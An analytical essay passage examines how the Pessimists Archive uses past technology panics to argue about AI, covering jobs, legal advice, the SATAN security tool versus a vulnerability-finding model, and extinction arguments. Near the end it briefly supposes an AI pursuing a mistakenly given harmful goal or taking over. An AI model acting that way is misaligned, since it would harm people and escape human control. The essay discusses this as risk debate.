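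algon33, in *The doomers were right*, extends the list to machines that put textile workers out of work and books that weakened the habit of memorising long poems. The poems are a matter of taste, but the textile workers lost their living by anyone's standards.

Other fears now look foolish partly because somebody acted on them. Feifer opens his *Post* article with the composer John Philip Sousa, who asked in 1906 whether machines would soon be singing babies to sleep, and he calls such fears "laughably wrong". That fear was mistaken, but Sousa also had a valid complaint about money, which one MetaFilter listener thought the podcast's episode on recorded music had passed over too quickly. Sousa earned a royalty on every copy of his sheet music, but a company could record the same tune without paying him. In 1909 Congress gave composers a right to payment for mechanical copies.

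Engineering has a similar history. A commenter on *AI risk and survivorship bias* observes that engines used to set vehicles on fire, and that designers made them safe through careful trial and error. Even fighter jets now carry firefighting equipment, the commenter adds, despite the extra weight. The post's author replies that you can't assume a new technology will allow that kind of correction. Cars are also still dangerous, and another MetaFilter listener cites 1.25 million road deaths worldwide in 2010. According to PreventionWeb's summary, five case studies in the European agency's 2013 report show the benefits of responding quickly to early warnings.

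Feifer ends the *Post* article by asking people to drop "meaningless resistance" and talk about sensible limits for children and safer forms of transport. But somebody usually has to raise the alarm before that conversation starts, and it is hard to know in advance which resistance will prove meaningless.

### What the research on panics supports

Feifer has relied on Amy Orben's work since at least 2020, and it supports part of his case. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with Mary Preston, a paediatrician who decided in 1941 that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Orben found the same questions about addiction and violence in research on comics, television, video games and social media. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists to investigate, but the scientists start from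 scratch because they have no shared theory to build on. Before they can produce a useful answer, a newer technology arrives and the cycle restarts.

A fear can therefore disappear without anyone having answered it. Orben writes that evidence has not eased these concerns and that society "simply moves on". She also argues that the past is an unreliable guide for policy because it is often too different from the future, and she expects harmful technologies to appear eventually. By the time their effects are clear, people may depend on them too much to change course easily. So she wants researchers to work faster, and governments to act before the evidence is complete and adjust their policies later.

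She has since pressed that point harder. According to the University of Cambridge, she and J. Nathan Matias argued in 2025 that technology companies use the slowness of science to resist regulation, and proposed testing remedies on less evidence than policymakers now demand. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025), which she co-wrote, describes the evidence on social media's effects as inconclusive: observational studies often find worrying associations, while randomised trials tend to find small, conflicting or no effects.

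In his 2022 book, excerpted in Future, Feifer retells Orben's cycle fairly accurately and reports her finding that technology use has only a tiny association with young people's well-being. He then advises readers to make a note the next time they love something they expected to hate, and to read it when the next new thing comes along. A reader who follows this advice will have a record only of mistaken first impressions, like the Pessimists Archive, because Feifer doesn't suggest writing down the ones that were right.

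### The makers' best reply

Feifer and Anslow can answer most of these objections by making a weaker claim, one that doesn't depend on how often past fears proved wrong. Pessimists Archive says on its *About* page that it looks back at old fears so that people can have "rational constructive debates" about new technology, without moral panic or established businesses protecting themselves. For that purpose, the clippings only have to show that sensible people, including doctors and professors, have repeatedly been alarmed by harmless things. They also show critics making much the same complaints about one device after another, such as that it isolates its users or corrupts the young. A complaint that people would make about almost anything new is weak evidence about any particular new thing.

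The reply is good, but it doesn't justify dismissing a warning just because it sounds familiar. The Pessimists Archive newsletter once cited a 1906 article headed "Chauffeur's Wrist, Typewriter Back and Telephone Ear" as an example of the "hypochondria" that comes with modern life. But typists do get bad backs, and doctors still use the name "chauffeur's fracture" for a break of the wrist that drivers suffered when an engine kicked back against the starting crank.

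Henderson's warning about leaded petrol also sounded like a panic, but he had evidence for it. Lead was a known poison, the compound added to petrol had already killed workers, and he could explain how the public would breathe it in and why most doctors would miss the symptoms. The doctors who warned women against bicycles could also describe a mechanism, but Feifer quotes no evidence from them comparable to the refinery deaths.

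## How has the project been applied to AI?

Anslow and Feifer both answer worries about AI with stories about people who once had similar worries. Anslow usually retells an old dispute that resembles a current one and adds a line or two on the parallel. Feifer uses the podcast's stories to argue that people will adapt. These comparisons are most useful for harms that people can see and recover from, such as lost jobs and hacked websites. They are little help in judging the claim that AI could kill everyone, although some admirers of the archive have used it to play down that claim.

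### Jobs, lawyers and a proof

*Robots Have Been About to Take All the Jobs for 100 Years* (Anslow, 2023), published less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, reviews a century of predictions that machines would put people out of work. In the 1920s, *The New York Times* reviewed a book on the subject under the headline "Will Machines Devour Man?", with a drawing of someone going into a sausage machine. During the Depression, Einstein blamed machines for the distress of the times, and Keynes wrote of a new disease, "technological unemployment". In 1995, Jeremy Rifkin warned of a "workless world" in *The End of Work*. Anslow points out that when the article appeared, the United States had just reported its best employment figures since the 1960s.

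This is stronger evidence than most of the archive's clippings because it follows a single prediction that kept failing for a century. Anslow also quotes people who disagreed at the time. President Eisenhower said in 1955 that such fears had plagued people for 150 years, and Henry Ford claimed that a hundred new jobs appeared for every one a machine took. Ford's figure was surely too high, but he was right that machines created more jobs than they took.

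In a comment on the essay, a reader objected that AI automates thinking itself and "really leaves nothing left for us." The reader wrote, "We're the horse now," referring to how cars left horses with no other work. Displaced workers used to recover by moving to jobs that machines couldn't do, so that history is less reassuring if AI can do those jobs too. Anslow concludes that the argument is about how fast technology will take jobs and how many it will create, and that people find it easier to picture the losses.

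Several of Anslow's other comparisons concern regulation. In articles for Freethink, he suggests that an attempt to ban fake photographs in 1912 has lessons for AI-altered images, and asks whether today's AI rules will look as outdated as the ones that classed Apple's Power Mac G4 as a "munition". They may well, but a limit on computing power can be sensible when officials set it and still become outdated.

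In March 2026, *New York Once Banned Free Legal Advice Over Radio* (Anslow, 2026) responded to a New York bill against using AI for legal aid by recounting the history of *Good Will Court*. This 1930s radio programme gave legal advice to real defendants, many of whom could not afford a lawyer. By 1936 it was among the ten most popular shows in America. Bar associations threatened to disbar any judge or lawyer who took part. A New York court then ruled that lawyers who gave free advice over the radio or in newspapers were guilty of professional misconduct. The programme lost its sponsors and went off the air.

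The parallel holds for motive, since lawyers stood to lose clients in both cases. *Good Will Court* is also a rare example in the archive of opponents winning. But judges and lawyers gave the advice on the show, so their competence was hardly in doubt. The main question about a chatbot's legal advice is whether it is correct, which can't be judged from the events of 1936.

Anslow turned to mathematics in October, in a post that Pessimists Archive lists as "The 1st Time Machines Mogged Mathematicians" ("mogged" is slang for outclassed). In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions share one. They reduced an infinite number of maps to a finite set of cases, but far too many for a person to check. A computer took more than 1,000 hours to check them, according to Scientific American's *How a Doodler’s Problem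 Sparked a Controversy in Math*, and mathematicians argued fiercely about the result.

Cook (2026) made a similar comparison in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, a month before Anslow's post. OpenAI had just proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time. Cook did not think this was "entirely different" from the 1976 proof, because machines still do what people tell them. But he noted that the earlier computer ran the program its users gave it and did not generate the proof, while OpenAI's machines did higher-level work under looser instructions. That is a large difference for a mathematician wondering what will be left to do. The 1976 dispute was also about what counts as a proof, and nobody was in danger while mathematicians settled it.

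### SATAN and Mythos

Anslow's most detailed comparison concerns Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that can find security flaws in software. Its abilities have worried people well outside the computer industry. According to Fortune, Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh has warned about the cybersecurity risks of such models. *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (Anslow, June 2026) compares this alarm with an earlier one over SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, which Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released free to the public in April 1995. The program searched networks for weaknesses that an administrator could repair or an intruder could exploit.

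Paul Cubbage of the research firm Dataquest compared the release to mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 random addresses. Donn Parker, a veteran security expert, thought the internet was about to be "completely wrecked" and wanted Farmer and Venema to control who got the program. They replied that wide access would push complacent administrators to fix their systems. It may already have been too late to control access, because Farmer revealed that the hacker Kevin Mitnick had stolen a copy. Farmer acknowledged that the release would cause "some serious damage to some people." He lost his job at Silicon Graphics shortly after the Justice Department threatened to investigate the company. Farmer and Venema had caused some of the alarm themselves by giving the program a provocative name and a satanic logo by the novelist Neil Gaiman.

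People downloaded more than 10,000 copies of SATAN within a few weeks, and the internet survived. A month after the release, Parker conceded that his predictions had not come true, though he thought it was only a matter of time. The internet's survival doesn't show that SATAN did no harm. Anslow gives no count of break-ins that used it, so we can't tell whether Farmer's milder prediction, that it would harm some people, was correct. Farmer's hopes did not work out very well either. In 1996 he used SATAN to audit thousands of websites and found flaws that the owners had still not fixed, although SATAN had been free for over a year.

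Anslow sees two differences between SATAN and Mythos. Mythos can repair the flaws it finds, which SATAN could not do. Anyone could have SATAN, but Anthropic was keeping Mythos from most people, like the "magic swords" that Farmer had accused Parker of reserving for "the computer gods".

Anthropic has since settled on a compromise, which it described in November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to the public and has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Parker would probably have liked this arrangement better than Farmer would have.

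SATAN could also do less by itself than an AI model can. It ran checks that its developers had written, and a person had to decide what to do with the results. An AI model can search for flaws that nobody has described before and keep working through a long task. The fact that the internet survived SATAN is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if everyone had Mythos.

The ability to write repairs is an advantage, but somebody still has to install them, and Farmer's audit showed that a free tool doesn't always get people to do so.

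### Feifer on adapting

Feifer drew at length on the history covered by Pessimists Archive in an interview with Ben Angel for another podcast, Beyond Unstoppable (2024). They probably recorded it in 2023, because they speak of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google as recent. Feifer says that nearly everything people experience repeats something earlier. When Angel complains that the public are guinea pigs for AI, Feifer replies that the public were guinea pigs for the telegraph too, and that releasing it was the only way to find out what it would do.

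On jobs, Feifer returns to Sousa, the composer from his 2018 article, who expected people to stop learning instruments once a machine could play for them. Feifer says, without giving figures, that the number learning went "wildly up" and that recording created work for DJs and audio technicians. Anslow, however, writes in his essay on automation that recorded sound had a visible effect on working musicians and seemed to confirm the fears of the 1930s.

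Feifer also tells Angel about factory knitters who lost their jobs to machines. According to a knitting historian he had interviewed, they began to experiment and created the regional styles we know today. He acknowledges the "terrible individual disruption" of losing a job, but the story doesn't show that the knitters earned a living from the new styles.

His best example comes from a law firm whose chief executive told him that the lawyers were worried about ChatGPT because they charged by the hour, and faster work would mean smaller bills. Feifer thinks this is excellent news, because everyone hates hourly billing and cheaper services could reach people who can't afford a lawyer now. As in Anslow's radio story, the profession's interests differ from the public's.

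He is suspicious of regulation, partly because he doubts that members of Congress understand the technology and partly because he thinks an American pause would let China decide what AI becomes. He does support requiring labels on anything made by AI.

When Angel brings up superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, Feifer talks about adaptability and jobs and never discusses extinction. The closest he comes is the Black Death, which he says killed more than 60 percent of Europe and left the surviving serfs able to demand pay. He concludes that "good things happen out of very bad things," but his example is reassuring only if some people survive.

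### The archive and extinction

Marc Andreessen used the archive more combatively in "Why AI Will Save the World", a 2023 essay for his venture capital firm, a16z. He wrote that its history of past panics made the pattern "vividly clear". He conceded that a panic doesn't mean there is nothing to worry about, since many new technologies have had bad outcomes. Then he called moral panics irrational by nature and said there was a "full-blown" one about AI. But people have to judge how serious a danger is before they can call the reaction to it a panic, and they can't judge the danger of AI from old newspapers.

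In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro (2023) used the same idea to ask lawmakers to "hit pause" on new rules for generative AI until the hysteria passed. That March, an open letter had called for AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

Andrew Ng wondered whether the archive would one day feature statements about AI and human extinction, "after the current wave of alarm" had died down. Pessimists Archive reprints the remark among its endorsements. The archive may well feature such statements if the alarm is false, but it could never contain a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it.

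According to McBride, Anslow does worry about one AI risk. McBride advertised their interview as being about "the only AI fear" that deserves to be taken seriously, but the written introduction doesn't name the fear. It mentions a "Frankenstein fallacy", and Tracinski credits Anslow with a "Black Mirror fallacy", named after the television series about technology going wrong. Both names suggest that people are treating fiction as evidence, which is also Andreessen's complaint about killer robots.

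Some early warnings about AI came from scientists. In June 2023 Anslow called the mathematician Norbert Wiener "the original AI doomer" in the title of a post for Pessimists Archive. Wiener died in 1964, long before anyone could build the systems people worry about now, so the age of his warning doesn't count against it.

### When the builders are worried

Much of the alarm in the archive came from outsiders, such as doctors and columnists, or from businesses that stood to lose money, but many of the warnings about AI come from people who built it. Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He later told a conference, Worth reported, that AI might surpass human intelligence in most domains within five or ten years and that people could use the time to build safeguards.

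Angel put this objection to Feifer, who answered that every technology has a creator who changes his mind, and that the press and Congress then treat him as more important than the rest of the industry. His example was the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham, who told a congressional hearing that comic books were harming children. But Wertham had not created comics, so he isn't much of a precedent for Hinton.

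Feifer and Andreessen both suspect some of the worried experts of self-interest. Both make a comparison with Prohibition, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because they profited from it. Strict rules might similarly benefit large AI companies that can afford to follow them. Skidelsky (2023) asked whether Elon Musk and others who wanted a pause were sincere or "merely jockeying for position". That is a reasonable question about anyone who owns an AI company, but it fits Hinton poorly, since he had left one. Andreessen, who invests in technology, also has money at stake.

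Andreessen's better point is that people who call AI dangerous while continuing to build it should be judged by their actions. But they may still be sincere. Farmer, for example, expected SATAN to hurt some people but released it because he thought it would do more good than harm.

Experts can also be wrong. One issue of the Pessimists Archive newsletter features Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the early chatbot ELIZA. In 1983 he dismissed a colleague's vision of millions of connected home computers, saying, "I think that won't work." He underestimated the technology, so his mistake gives little reason to worry less about AI.

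Feifer also accuses Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of social media, of making money from people's fear of technology. In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, Harris says people first dismissed worries about social media as a moral panic, then called the harm inevitable once data came in. Harris overstates how settled the data are, since Bak-Coleman and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. But Feifer gives both responses about AI in a single interview, saying that the fears repeat old ones and that there is no point debating whether AI should happen because "AI is here."

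### No second try

Feifer's argument about the telegraph assumes that people can release a technology, see what goes wrong and correct it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects that assumption for AI smarter than people. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, he argued that humanity would not learn from getting it wrong the first time, because everyone would be dead. He therefore wanted to "shut it all down" and thought a six-month pause was far too little.

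The letter asking for the pause said that labs should develop powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. Reason (2023) replied that this would take nearly perfect foresight, "which humans demonstrably lack." The criticism is fair, and few past inventions would have met the letter's standard. But the same lack of foresight means that nobody can promise a system is safe.

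Andreessen denies that any such danger exists. In his view, AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He also complains that people who fear AI offer no testable hypothesis. It is reasonable to ask for one, but a program doesn't have to be alive to pursue a harmful goal that someone gave it by mistake.

AI's owners might also use it to cause harm on purpose, even if it has no desires of its own. In Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, the AI researcher David Krueger describes a future in which companies and governments use AI for mass surveillance and manipulation, and ordinary people lose any serious say in decisions.

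The science writer Matt Ridley has a different answer to the fear that AI will take over. As McBride summarises it, the world is already full of hostile agents, from computer viruses to coronaviruses, and none of them takes over because they have to compete for the same resources. Ridley expects AI systems to compete in the same way, and his advice is to "use an AI to catch an AI." That is sensible up to a point, and security teams already use AI to find flaws before attackers do. But competition in nature did not stop humans, an unusually intelligent species, from spreading across the planet and driving many other species extinct.
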